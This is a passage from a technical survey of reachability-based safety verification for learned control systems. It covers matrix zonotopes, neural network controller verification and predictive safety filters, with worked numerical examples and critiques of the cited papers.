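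Errors in the measured states are harder to handle than process noise because they enter both X₊ and D, and their combined effect depends on the unknown A. Alanwar and colleagues used the true A to compute the bound they needed when they tested their method with such errors. A practical variant doesn't need this bound and gave the smallest sets in that test, but its guarantee holds only if the data include the most extreme errors.

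The assumption of linearity matters too. For a simulated chemical reactor, which is nonlinear, the sets computed with the matrix zonotope did not contain the reactor model's reachable sets. A check based on the computed sets could therefore pass even though the reactor can break the limit.

### Why the sets are zonotopes

Boxes would be simpler, but they grow when the system rotates them. If A rotates the state by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square around a rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original. If we enclose the set in a new box at every step, then after eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

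In the five-state example, the matrix turns the first two states by about 11.5 degrees per step and shrinks them by 5%. Enclosing them in a new square box at each step would still make the box grow by 12% each time, because 0.9323 + 0.1890 = 1.121. Without inputs and noise, the true set would shrink to 0.61 times its original size after ten steps, but the box would be 3.1 times as wide as at the start, which alone could make a stable system fail the check.

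Multiplying a zonotope's centre and each of its generators by a known matrix gives its image under that matrix exactly. Adding noise bounded by a zonotope is also exact, because the sum of two zonotopes has the generators of both. SafeMPC, by contrast, has to enclose the sum of two ellipsoids in a new ellipsoid at every step.

Generators also need little memory. A box in 20 dimensions has over a million corners but only 20 generators.

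### Too many generators

The number of generators grows very fast when the matrices are uncertain. In the five-state example, the matrix zonotope has 30 generators, the starting set has five, and the input and the noise have one each. Without simplification, the reachable set would have 217 generators after one step, 6,789 after two, 210,521 after three and over 6.5 million after four.

Order reduction replaces a zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators. A common method keeps the longest generators and encloses the contribution of the rest in a box, which needs only one generator per dimension.

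For example, take a zonotope centred at zero with the long generators (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the short generators (0.1, 0.05), (0.1, −0.05) and (0, 0.1). The largest value of x₁ + x₂ is 2.3. The short generators fit into a box with half-width 0.2 in each coordinate, and replacing them with this box raises the largest value to 2.4. Enclosing the entire zonotope in a box would raise it to 4.4.

The system rotates the new box at the next step, and a later reduction may enclose it in another box. The wrapping effect therefore returns, but mostly for the short generators. Keeping more generators reduces the loss of precision but increases the computing time.

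### Where probability enters

If the noise always stays within the assumed limit and the system is linear, the sets contain the true state with certainty.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the engineer has to choose a limit that all the draws stay within with high probability. Suppose each transition has one noise value, the data contain 200 transitions and the check covers 20 future steps. A 99% guarantee then has to hold jointly for 220 draws. By the union bound, each draw may exceed the limit with a probability of at most 0.01/220, which requires a limit of about 4.1 standard deviations. With independent noise in five states, there are 1,100 draws and the limit rises to about 4.4 standard deviations. The limit grows slowly with the number of draws, but if the machine runs forever, the noise will eventually exceed any finite limit.

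The noise stays within a limit of two standard deviations for all 200 recorded transitions in only about one in 11,000 data sets. The constrained matrix zonotope excludes the true matrices if even one noise value exceeds the limit. The plain matrix zonotope can still contain them. If all 200 transitions start from x = 1, the formula averages the noise, and the average almost never exceeds two standard deviations. Even then, the noise would stay within the limit for all 20 future steps only 39% of the time.

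### From estimation error to tighter limits

An alternative is to estimate A and B by least squares and bound the error of the estimate. Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, do this for a controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared states and inputs, subject to linear limits on both. They assume that independent, bounded noise acts at each step, and they require the state and input limits to hold for every such noise sequence over an infinite horizon.

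Dean and colleagues' learning controller applies a safe feedback law plus small random inputs, which make the data more informative. With probability at least 1 − δ, the errors in the estimates of A and B are at most a constant times √((n+d)/T), up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of states, d the number of inputs and T the number of steps. Unlike the plain matrix zonotope, this bound shrinks with more data of the same kind, and halving it takes about four times as many steps. But the bound depends on unknown properties of the true system, so an engineer can use it to see how fast the error shrinks but not to calculate the error for a particular machine. Dean and colleagues point out that methods such as bootstrapping, which re-estimates the model from resampled data, usually give tighter bounds in practice.

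Writing the state as a sum of the effects of all past disturbances turns the error into tighter limits. Suppose the estimates are a = 1 and b = 1, the controller applies u = −0.5x, and the system starts at zero. Each disturbance then loses half its effect at every step, so disturbances of at most 0.1 can move the state by at most 0.1 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.2.

If a and b may each be wrong by up to 0.1, the model error adds noise of up to 0.1|x| + 0.1|u|. The effects of a unit disturbance add up to 2 on the state and 1 on the input, so the relative error is τ = 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3. The additional margin is τ/(1−τ) × 0.2 = 0.086, so the check passes only if the limit is at least 0.286. This is exactly how far the state can go in the worst system, with a = 1.1 and b = 0.9.

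The published condition is weaker because it requires only the larger of the two terms, 0.2, to be at most τ. It would accept a limit of 0.25, which the worst system can exceed. Requiring the sum of the two terms to be at most τ corrects this.

A common alternative treats the model error as ordinary noise and bounds it over the whole allowed region. Dean and colleagues test their method on a double integrator, in which the input changes the velocity and the velocity changes the position. The states must stay within ±8 and the inputs within ±4, and the noise is at most 0.1. With errors of 0.1 in A and B, the alternative would have to allow for an extra disturbance of up to 0.1 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.2, twelve times the largest noise. Wider limits would make this disturbance larger, but they would not affect the margin in Dean and colleagues' method, which grows with the starting state.

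The first controller also needs rough prior estimates of A and B with valid error bounds. Dean and colleagues note that no safety guarantee would be possible without them. On the double integrator, the tightened problem behind their cost guarantee had no solution for estimation errors of 0.05 or more, but its solution was nearly optimal for errors of 0.03 or less. Error usually shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data, so going from 0.05 to 0.03 takes about 2.8 times as much data.

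Dean and colleagues improve the controller only after learning ends. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (2021) explains that simply updating the controller during learning can leave the planner without a feasible solution or cause the system to break the limits. The paper proposes an algorithm that avoids both problems during a single run.

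### Predictive control for a heated room

*Data-Driven Tube-Based Zonotopic Predictive Control With Nonconvex Layered Terminal Sets* (Zhang, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2026) uses matrix zonotopes for model predictive control. The controller plans with one model from the set of matrices that fit the data and treats the difference between this model and the true system as extra noise. A fixed feedback law keeps the true state in a tube around the plan, and the planner tightens the limits by the size of the tube. As in SafeMPC, the plan must end in a terminal safe set. The backup controller here is the feedback law.

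Earlier versions used an ellipsoid as the terminal set, which can be much smaller than necessary. Zhang and colleagues instead sample 15 matrices from the data-driven set, compute the largest suitable region for each, and intersect the regions. Computing each region requires working backwards in time, so they also derive a set of possible inverse matrices from the data. They argue that these inverses exist because every matrix in the set shrinks the state, but this is not enough, since the zero matrix also shrinks the state and has no inverse.

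They tested both terminal sets on a simulated room with a radiator. The indoor temperature must stay between 20 and 24 °C, and the controller plans in steps of four minutes. The data consist of 20 trajectories of length five. The paper gives the disturbance limit as 2, which cannot be in degrees because it would cover the whole allowed temperature range. The table shows in how many of 120 trials the planner found a plan.

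| Horizon | Ellipsoid | New terminal set | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 96 (80%) | 120 (100%) | 0.31 s and 0.33 s |
| 5 steps | 108 (90%) | 120 (100%) | 0.41 s and 0.42 s |
| 8 steps | 114 (95%) | 120 (100%) | 0.63 s and 0.64 s |
| 11 steps | 120 (100%) | 120 (100%) | 0.88 s and 0.99 s |

If the trials used the same starting states for every horizon, all 24 failures at the two-step horizon were false alarms, since the planner with the ellipsoid also found a plan from those states with an 11-step horizon. A longer horizon helps here because it leaves more time to reach the small terminal set, and the tube has a fixed size, unlike SafeMPC's ellipsoids.

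The larger terminal set has a weaker guarantee. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 59 newly sampled matrices and found no failures, which gives 95% confidence that it fails for at most 5% of matrices sampled this way. This is not a 95% guarantee for a particular room, because the room's matrices are fixed and were not drawn by the sampling procedure. They state in their theorem that the limits hold at all times, with no probability attached, but the proof requires a feasible plan at every step, and whether one exists depends on the sampled terminal set.

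### Fitting the noise to the measurements

All these methods need a noise limit set in advance. Too large a limit leaves too many models possible, while one that is too small may rule out every model. In the single-state example, a limit of 0.02 would leave no value of a that fits both transitions. The plain matrix zonotope always contains at least its centre, so it does not show when the limit is too small.

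*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2025) estimates the uncertainty from the data instead. The method looks for the model with the smallest reachable sets that still contain every measurement at the corresponding time step. The engineer chooses the directions of the generators, and the algorithm finds their lengths and the centre of the uncertainty. If the model's equations are known, this is a linear program, which computers can solve reliably. The method can also fit unknown parameters or the equations themselves, but the search may then stop at a solution that is only locally the best.

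If a model's reachable sets contained those of the real system for every initial state and input, any limit that holds for the model would also hold for the system. Lützow and Althoff stress that finite data can establish this containment only for the recorded measurements. In the single-state example, the model x⁺ = 0.75x + 0.08 reproduces both transitions exactly without any noise, but the true system has a = 0.8 and noise of up to 0.05, so the model's reachable sets would be far too small.

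Alanwar and colleagues raised the noise limit to 0.03 and compared their sets with those of a fitted model from an earlier method of this kind. Their sets were conservative at this noise level but are guaranteed to contain the future states, while the fitted model's sets have no such guarantee.

Lützow and Althoff require the safety check of a fitted model to use the same reachability algorithm as the fitting, or a more conservative one. If the fitting algorithm pads its reachable sets, the padding may cover some of the measurements, making the fitted uncertainty too small. A more precise algorithm could then produce sets that no longer contain all the recorded data.

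## A neural network as the controller

In the cases so far, the dynamics were uncertain, but the inputs were easy to check because the feedback was linear. When the controller is a neural network, the check has to bound the inputs first, even if the engineer knows the dynamics exactly.

The standard test system is the double integrator, an object with position p and velocity v whose input u is its acceleration. With steps of one second,

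p⁺ = p + v + 0.5u and v⁺ = v + u.

In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) control the system with a network that has two hidden layers of five neurons each. They trained the network on 2,420 examples from a model predictive controller that limited position to ±5 and both velocity and acceleration to ±1. The network only imitates that controller, so it may break limits that the original enforced.

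### Straight lines around a ReLU

Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a constant and passes on ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The kink at 0 makes the network hard to analyse, so verification tools enclose each ReLU between two straight lines.

If z lies between −1 and 2, the upper line is 2(z+1)/3. It meets the ReLU at both ends of the range and exceeds it by 2/3 at z = 0. For a range from −m to M, the upper line is M(z+m)/(M+m), which exceeds the ReLU by mM/(M+m) at 0. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. If the range lies entirely on one side of 0, the ReLU is a straight line there, so the bounds are exact.

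Li and colleagues explain how their tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, applies these lines to a whole network, working backward from the output. The output is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. To bound it from above, the tool replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower line. This gives a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, and the tool repeats the replacement until only the network's inputs remain. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The lines depend on the range of each neuron's z, which the tool can find by applying the same procedure to the part of the network before that neuron.

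Linear functions give tighter bounds than intervals passed forward through the network. Suppose one neuron outputs z + 3 and another z + 2, with z between −1 and 2. Their difference is always 1. If we keep only their intervals, 2 to 5 and 1 to 4, the difference could be anything from −2 to 4.

### Enclosing the closed loop

For example, a network with a single neuron, u = −ReLU(p + v), brakes only if the position would be positive after another second at the current velocity. Suppose p starts between −0.5 and 1.5 and v between −0.5 and 0.5, so that z = p + v starts between −1 and 2.

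The simplest approach bounds the network first and then the dynamics. The input lies between −2 and 0, and the next position is z + 0.5u, so it lies between −2 and 2. But this calculation combines the hardest braking with states in which the network does not brake.

The linear bounds keep the link between state and input. With α = 1, they are u ≤ −z and u ≥ −2(z+1)/3. The next position is then at most z − 0.5z = 0.5z, which never exceeds 1, and at least z − (z+1)/3, which is never less than −1. These position bounds are exact. The lower bound on the next velocity is v − 2(p+v+1)/3, which reaches its minimum of −1.83 at p = 1.5 and v = −0.5. The true minimum is −1.5. The bound is lower because z is 1 at that state, where the upper line overshoots the ReLU by 1/3.

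| | Next position | Next velocity |
|---|---|---|
| True range | −1 to 1 | −1.5 to 0.5 |
| Linear bounds | −1 to 1 | −1.83 to 0.5 |
| Network and dynamics bounded separately | −2 to 2 | −2.5 to 0.5 |

A position limit of 1.2 passes with the linear bounds but fails with the separate ones. The requirement that the velocity stay above −1.6 fails with both, although the system satisfies it.

For a limit that combines position and velocity, bounding the combination directly is better. The next value of p + v is p + 2v + 1.5u. Since u ≤ −z, this is at most 0.5(v − p), which never exceeds 0.5. Adding the separate upper bounds in the table would give 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

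Everett and colleagues do the same for any limit a·x ≤ b. For each network output, they use the upper line if a larger output would increase a·x at the next step, and the lower line otherwise. They then only need to compute a support value of the current set. If the set is a polytope, they use a linear program. If it is a box, they use the formula from the first worked example, which is about 13 times faster. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of directions they bound.

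Checking the input limits requires only the bounds on the network itself. Here u can reach −2, so a limit of ±1 fails. This violation is real because the network outputs −2 at the state p = 1.5, v = 0.5.

### Splitting the starting set

Splitting the starting set at p = 0.5 removes the false alarm about the velocity. In the right half, z lies between 0 and 2, so the ReLU is linear and the bound is exactly −1.5. In the left half, z lies between −1 and 1, and the bound is −1. Both bounds are above the limit of −1.6, so the whole set satisfies the limit.

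Halving the velocity range instead would only improve the bound from −1.83 to −1.7, and the check would still fail. Under a rule described by Li and colleagues, the tool multiplies the size of each coordinate's coefficient in the linear bound by the width of that coordinate's range, then cuts the coordinate with the largest product. In the example, the products are 2/3 × 2 = 1.33 for the position and 1/3 × 1 = 0.33 for the velocity.

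Smaller pieces generally give tighter bounds, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the state dimension. Dividing each coordinate into four intervals gives 16 pieces for the double integrator, which has two states, 4,096 for a system with six states, and over a million for one with ten. Alpha-beta-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics card, and it splits only those it has not yet verified.

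Everett and colleagues also use simulation to decide where to cut. They simulate trajectories from random starting states and draw a box around the simulated states. The algorithm then repeatedly halves the piece whose computed set extends furthest beyond that box. The simulations only guide the cuts, so the final sets still contain every reachable state.

In high dimensions, a tool can split neurons instead. It handles the cases where a neuron's z is positive and negative separately, and represents the ReLU exactly in each. If z could have either sign for k neurons, there are at most 2ᵏ combinations, however many states the system has. Everett and colleagues' network has ten hidden neurons, so there are at most 1,024 combinations per step.

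### Results on the double integrator

Everett and colleagues compared several methods over five steps. They measured error as the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1. Reach-LP is their own method. The earlier Reach-SDP uses semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that is slower but gives tighter bounds.

| Method | Time | Error |
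|---|---|---|
| Network and dynamics separately, linear bounds | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| Network and dynamics separately, intervals with splitting | 0.888 s | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 pieces | 0.263 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 pieces | 670 s | 12 |

The first and third methods bound each ReLU with the same kind of lines. Keeping the link between state and input makes the area about 400 times smaller and takes no extra time. Splitting helps more than the better optimisation, since Reach-LP with 16 pieces is tighter and 160 times faster than Reach-SDP without splitting.

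The errors look enormous partly because the controller steers all the states towards the same point, which makes the simulated box very small, and partly because they are errors in area. An error of 34 corresponds to sides about six times too long, and an error of 1,590 to sides 40 times too long.

Whether the check passes depends on this difference. Everett and colleagues required the object to end within 0.5 of the target position with a velocity of at most 0.25, and to have a position below 0.35. They list Reach-LP and the split version of Reach-SDP as the methods that verified this. They presumably mean the split version of Reach-LP, because unsplit Reach-LP gives larger sets than unsplit Reach-SDP, which they do not list.

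Linear bounds also scale well to deeper networks. For a network with ten hidden layers of five neurons each, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds and Reach-LP took less than 0.75. For a model of a space station component with 270 states, Reach-LP needed about 25 seconds. Splitting would be infeasible there, because halving every coordinate once would produce 2²⁷⁰ (about 10⁸¹) pieces.

*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) reports tighter sets in less time than Reach-LP on the same double integrator. It uses adaptive splitting and interval bounds that keep the link between state and input. But it gives the hidden layers as 10 and 5 neurons instead of 5 and 5, so its figures may not be comparable with those in the table.

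### Clipping the output

An engineer can guarantee that the inputs stay within their limits by clipping the network's output, which means replacing any value outside the limits with the nearest limit. The inputs then don't need to be checked. A real motor clips anyway, because it cannot deliver more than its maximum.

Clipping the controller's output changes the closed loop, so the reachable sets have to describe the clipped controller. For example, if we clip the single-neuron controller to ±1, the state p = 1.5, v = 0.5 receives an input of −1 instead of −2, and the next position is 1.5 instead of 1. The input now respects its limit, but the next position breaks the limit of 1.2.

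Everett and colleagues build the clipping into the network with two additional ReLUs. For limits of ±1,

clip(u) = 1 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(u + 1)).

For instance, an output of u = −2 gives 1 − ReLU(2 − 0) = −1. The tool can then analyse the extended network like any other, but the two new ReLUs also need lines around them, which can make the sets larger. Their lower lines have to be flat (α = 0) because a sloping line drops below 0 for negative z, and the computed inputs could then exceed the limits that the clipping enforces.

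### One step at a time or the whole horizon

All the sets so far cover a single step. For a longer horizon, a tool can enclose the states in a box after each step and compute the next step from that box. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) calls this concrete analysis. In symbolic analysis, the tool treats several steps as one large function of the starting state and encloses only the result.

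The single-neuron controller, again without clipping, shows the difference between concrete and symbolic analysis. After one step, the linear bounds give a box with positions from −1 to 1 and velocities from −1.83 to 0.5. In this box p + v can reach 1.5, so concrete analysis allows a position of up to 0.75 after the second step. Symbolic analysis uses the bound of 0.5 on p + v, which was computed as a function of the starting state, and obtains a position of at most 0.25.

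| | Position after two steps |
|---|---|
| True range | −1.5 to 0.25 |
| Symbolic analysis | −1.5 to 0.25 |
| Concrete analysis | −2.83 to 0.75 |

After the first step, the object can be at position 1 only if its velocity is −1.5, but the box also includes position 1 with a velocity of 0.5. This is the same kind of loss as the wrapping effect in the linear case.

Symbolic analysis takes more computation than analysing one step at a time because the function it analyses contains a copy of the network for every step. Everett and colleagues work one step at a time, but they name the accumulation of error over many steps as an open problem and suggest computing several steps at once. Akinwande and colleagues combine the two approaches by analysing blocks of up to ten steps symbolically and enclosing the states in a box between blocks.

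### Nonlinear systems and time limits

The double integrator has linear dynamics, but Akinwande and colleagues test their method, FaBRIC, on three nonlinear systems from the ARCH competition for verification tools. Each system has three sizes of network, the largest with four times as many neurons as the smallest. They enclose the nonlinear dynamics between piecewise linear bounds and describe each ReLU with a variable that is 0 when the ReLU is inactive and 1 when it is active. A solver then searches for the largest and smallest value of every state. Solving with these variables is more precise than bounding each ReLU with straight lines, but much slower.

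FaBRIC also computes reachable sets forwards from the starting states for most of the horizon's steps. For the remaining steps, it works backwards from the forbidden region, collecting every state from which some disturbance could lead there. The system is safe if no forward set touches the forbidden region and the last forward set touches none of the backward sets. The table compares the time for this check with the time for a purely forward analysis, with ranges covering the three network sizes.

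| System | States | Steps | Forward only | FaBRIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart (TORA) | 4 | 20 | 2–3 s | 6–9 s |
| Simplified car | 4 | 50 | 1,158–2,928 s | 260–409 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 10 | 5,823–7,223 s | 3,459–4,182 s |

FaBRIC is about three times slower on the easy system and 4 to 7 times faster on the car. For the aircraft, it needs about an hour to cover ten steps, so an engineer would have to run the check before deployment and repeat it whenever the network changes. The number of neurons affected the running time less than the choice of system did. Going from the smallest network to the largest added 3% to the time for the forward analysis of the aircraft, but more than doubled the time for the car.

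The forward analysis also determines whether the system reaches its goal, while FaBRIC needs a second run to do this. With both runs included, FaBRIC is still 2 to 4 times faster than the forward analysis on the car but takes up to twice as long on the aircraft.

The older methods in the same study often ran out of time. For backward sets over five steps, Akinwande and colleagues allowed 900 seconds per solver call, and HyBReach-MILP, a leading earlier method, frequently exceeded this limit on the car and the aircraft. A solver that stops early still returns a valid bound, but a loose one. HyBReach-MILP's sets for the aircraft had a volume of 373,000, against 125 for the new method. Much of this improvement comes from repeating the search. The new method first searches the whole operating region, then only within the set it has found, until the set stops shrinking. Without the repetition,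 its volume was 25,700.

BURNS, an earlier method for finding states that are certain to reach a goal, produced no usable set for six of the nine combinations of system and network. Akinwande and colleagues had to reimplement BURNS from its published description, so the original might do better. For the aircraft, they also ran both older methods with coarser bounds, because finer ones led to timeouts.

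Alpha-beta-CROWN first searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with a single pass of linear bounds, and splits the problem into pieces only if both fail. If time runs out before every piece has passed, it returns "unknown". The default limit for computing bounds is 360 seconds. Li and colleagues do not report how often their tool returns "unknown" or how that rate depends on the size of the network, so it is hard to predict whether a given controller can be verified.

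Because the bounds are differentiable functions of the network's weights, engineers can train the network to make its computed bounds more likely to respect the limits. Li and colleagues report that a controller trained this way for a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

### From a certain verdict to a probability

These guarantees are deterministic. If the dynamics and disturbance bounds are correct, every trajectory from the starting set respects the limits. For example, Everett and colleagues assume that process noise and measurement errors stay within known intervals, and use their worst-case values at every step. For a simulated quadrotor with six states and such noise, Reach-LP took 0.11 seconds to analyze 12 steps (1.2 seconds of flight).

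An engineer can treat the error of a learned model in the same way. Suppose that, with probability at least 99%, a model predicts the next position to within 0.1 for every state and input in some region. In the single-neuron example, adding 0.1 to the largest next position gives 1.1, which is still within the limit of 1.2. For the second step, symbolic analysis gives a position of at most 0.4, up from 0.25. Both results hold whenever the model's error bound holds, so the probability that the object stays within the limit at both steps is at least 99%.

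As in SafeMPC, the probability does not fall with the number of steps. Splitting the starting set does not lower it either. The engineer can retrain the network until it passes without weakening the guarantee, using the same error bound each time. Statistical verification of large networks, which relies on sampled runs, would need a correction for repeated attempts. Other uncertain assumptions lower the probability. If process noise also stays within its limits at all steps with probability 99%, both assumptions hold together with probability at least 98%, by the union bound.

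This argument requires an error bound that holds for all states and inputs in the region simultaneously, like the Gaussian process band in SafeMPC. The check must also confirm that the reachable sets and the inputs stay inside the region, since the bound of 0.1 may not hold outside it. If the region is a polytope, these conditions are also linear constraints.

Treating the model error as a disturbance loses the dependence between steps, as step-by-step propagation did in the lane change. Symbolic analysis preserves this dependence only for the network and the known part of the dynamics, so it does not restore it for the model error.

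## Larger learned models and real vehicles

FaBRIC needed about an hour to check one neural-network controller for an aircraft over ten steps. A controller that is still learning changes too often for such a long check. Engineers can instead check its actions one at a time with a safety filter, a program between the controller and the machine. The filter lets an action through only if a plan that passes the check can follow it, and otherwise changes the action. It has to finish before the next action is due, which on a racing car may be 20 milliseconds later.

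### Filtering an agent's actions

At each step the agent proposes an action a, and the filter searches for a plan u₀, u₁, … that minimises |a − u₀|² while keeping all reachable sets and inputs within the limits and the last reachable set inside a terminal safe set. The filter then applies u₀, which equals a if a plan starting with a can meet these constraints. If the search finds no plan that meets them, the filter continues with the last one that did.

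The conditions are the same as SafeMPC's, but the objective is different. The agent can use any learning method, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how the agent chose a. But applying the nearest safe input can leave the system stuck until the agent proposes a different input, as in Koller and colleagues' integer example.

GPs become slow as data accumulate, so Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues use neural networks as the model in their predictive safety filter, UPSi (*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*).

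### Tubes from five networks

UPSi's model is a group of five networks. Each predicts the mean of the next state and the variance of the process noise. The filter takes the harmonic mean of the five variances and combines the five means, giving more weight to networks that predict less noise. The spread of the five means around the combined mean is the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

For a single state variable, let s² be the combined noise variance and d² the variance of the five means. The ratio s²/(s² + d²) is 1 when the networks' means are identical and falls toward 0 as they spread apart. UPSi averages this ratio over all state variables and treats a state-input pair as certain if the average reaches a threshold ξ. With one variable and ξ = 0.9, a pair is certain if d is at most a third of s. Every plan must stay within the region of certain pairs.

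The tube grows in much the same way as SafeMPC's. The next ellipsoid's centre is the combined mean prediction, and a linear map F = A + BK, built from the networks' average slopes, transforms the current shape matrix P into FPFᵀ. Two further sets are then added:

- The noise adds an ellipsoid with shape matrix εΣ, where Σ is the predicted noise covariance and ε determines where to cut off the Gaussian. With four state variables, ε = 13.3 keeps 99% of the draws.
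- The linearisation adds a ball with radius ½ℓ(r + rᵤ)² + ℓ′√ε·√(r² + rᵤ²). Here r is the ellipsoid's longest semi-axis and rᵤ the largest deviation of the input from the plan. The constants ℓ and ℓ′ bound how fast the slopes of the dynamics and the noise level change.

UPSi encloses each sum with the same formula as SafeMPC, but its tube omits the βσ term that SafeMPC adds to allow for model error. UPSi uses the networks' disagreement only to determine where plans may go, not to set the tube's width.

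The proof that these ellipsoids contain the reachable sets therefore needs strong assumptions:

- The process noise never exceeds a known bound.
- Throughout the certain region, every network predicts at least as much noise as there really is.
- The mean prediction has no error there.
- The dynamics are smooth, and the engineer knows ℓ and ℓ′.

The second and third assumptions concern calibration, meaning that the model's predicted uncertainty matches its actual errors. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that suitable initial variances can enforce the second assumption and that the third typically holds for large enough networks. They cite earlier experiments in support but don't prove either claim. Networks trained only on data from dry roads may make similar predictions about the grip on ice that are all wrong.

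Averaging over the state variables can also hide uncertainty about one of them. The drone in the experiments has 12 state variables, and the threshold ξ is 0.9. If the networks' predictions match perfectly on 11 variables but differ so much on the twelfth that it contributes 0 to the average, the average is still 11/12 ≈ 0.917, and the state counts as certain.

Safety during learning also requires an initial controller that keeps the system in a terminal safe set and produces enough data to make the model certain throughout that set. The region where the model is certain must not shrink from one episode to the next, and the noise estimates must not get worse. To prove recursive feasibility, the paper also assumes that the terminal controller keeps the computed ellipsoids inside the terminal set, and that replanning never produces a larger ellipsoid for the same future time.

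### Three simulated tasks

Frauenknecht and colleagues first tested the tube on a simulated cart-pole, using a model trained on plenty of data and the true values of the constants. The ellipsoids contained all 100,000 simulated trajectories.

The learning experiments use a simplified filter. Its tube follows P⁺ = FPFᵀ + Σ and applies the factor ε only at the end, so noise variances add instead of noise bounds. The filter also omits feedback, requires certainty only at the centre of each set, and lets the solver break limits at a high penalty. The terminal set grows from earlier solutions, and the initial controller may not work everywhere in it. If a stored plan runs out, the filter therefore applies the agent's unchecked action. The paper acknowledges that these simplifications break the formal guarantee.

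The comparison is with XMPSC, an earlier filter that also uses groups of networks but does not keep plans in certain regions.

| | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables, inputs | 2, 1 | 4, 1 | 12, 4 |
| Task | Swing up | Move 1 m to the right | Climb from 0.5 m to 1 m |
| State limits | Angle and speed | Position ±2.4 m, pole ±24° | Roll and pitch ±10° |
| Horizon | 10 steps | 15 steps | 9 steps |
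| ε (share of Gaussian inside) | 2.41 (70%) | 9.59 (95%) | 10.2 (40%) |
| Steps without a plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Steps without a plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Actions changed by UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| UPSi's computing time per step | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

UPSi had fewer constraint violations during training than XMPSC, and the improvement was larger on the cart-pole and the drone. Its returns were similar to those of the same learning method without a filter. The paper plots both results over eight repetitions but gives no numbers. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that XMPSC's plans exploit model errors. A search for plans that pass the check tends to find places where the model's predictions are too optimistic, and the certainty threshold excludes many of these places.

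The drone's 40% is less alarming than it looks because it refers to the whole 12-dimensional ellipsoid. For a single linear limit, the ellipsoid leaves a margin of √10.2 = 3.2 standard deviations, which a Gaussian variable exceeds with a probability of 0.07%. The pendulum's margin is only 1.55 standard deviations, for a probability of 6%.

These figures are for a mean prediction with no error. Suppose instead that it is off by s/3 at every step, always in the same direction, for a state variable whose deviations neither grow nor shrink. After the pendulum's ten steps, the error has moved the state by 3.3s. The noise then has a standard deviation of 3.2s, and the tube's margin is 4.9s. If the tube just touches a limit in that direction, the error raises the probability of exceeding the limit from 6% to 31%.

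UPSi changed at least 81% of the drone's actions. The changes may have been small, since UPSi searches for the acceptable action closest to the original. But the paper doesn't report how many of the original actions would have led to a violation, so it is unclear how many of the changes were necessary.

The computation currently takes too long for a real drone. The size of the networks is unlikely to be the main cause, because they had only two layers of 16 neurons. The shape matrix probably adds more computing time, because with 12 state variables it has 78 different entries at every step of the plan.

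### Racing with a Gaussian approximation

In *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017) met a much tighter deadline by giving up the guarantee. Their controller computed a new input every 20 ms for miniature remote-controlled racing cars. They chose practical approximations because, they write, strict over-approximations are typically very conservative and slow to compute.

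Their controller treats the state as Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The mean follows the learned model, and the covariance follows its linear approximation,

Σ⁺ = FΣFᵀ + S,

where S contains the GP's variance and the process noise. The controller then tightens each limit a·x ≤ b to

a·μ + q√(aᵀΣa) ≤ b.

The number q is a quantile of the standard Gaussian distribution, for example 2 for a probability of 97.7% or 2.33 for 99%.

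This has the same form as the ellipsoid test, with Q = q²Σ. If the car in the first worked example has standard deviations of 0.1 m and 0.15 m/s, then q = 2 gives Q = diag(0.04, 0.09), and the largest value of x₁ + x₂ is again 0.861.

But the sets grow very differently. In the single-coordinate example without the Lipschitz term, r⁺ = 0.9r + 0.05, the half-width levelled off at 0.5. If the 0.05 is βσ with β = 2, then σ = 0.025. The Gaussian approximation adds variances, so the variance v follows v⁺ = 0.81v + 0.025². The standard deviation levels off at 0.057, so the margin for q = 2 is only 0.115.

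Adding variances is correct when the errors at different steps are independent, but g is a fixed function, so its error may have the same sign along the whole trajectory. A constant error of one standard deviation would push the state 0.25 away from the plan, more than twice the margin. Ignoring the dependence between steps makes the sets too small here, although it makes step-by-step worst-case sets too large. This probably helps explain why sets built by adding variances failed to cover the sampled trajectories in Prajapat and colleagues' pendulum test.

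The Gaussian shape is also an approximation, because a Gaussian state that passes through a nonlinear function is no longer Gaussian. Hewing and colleagues show that prediction errors remain even if the mean and variance are exact. Their method also gives no bound on the linearisation error and does not require the plan to end in a terminal safe set.

Finally, the probability applies to each step separately, so it gives no joint guarantee for a whole lap.

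To cover n limits together at one step with probability p, the union bound uses the quantile at 1 − (1−p)/n, but Hewing and colleagues print p/n. With p = 99% and four limits, the printed formula gives q = −0.68, which would loosen the limits. The correct value is 2.81. In practice, they recommend constraining each limit separately, which avoids the formula.

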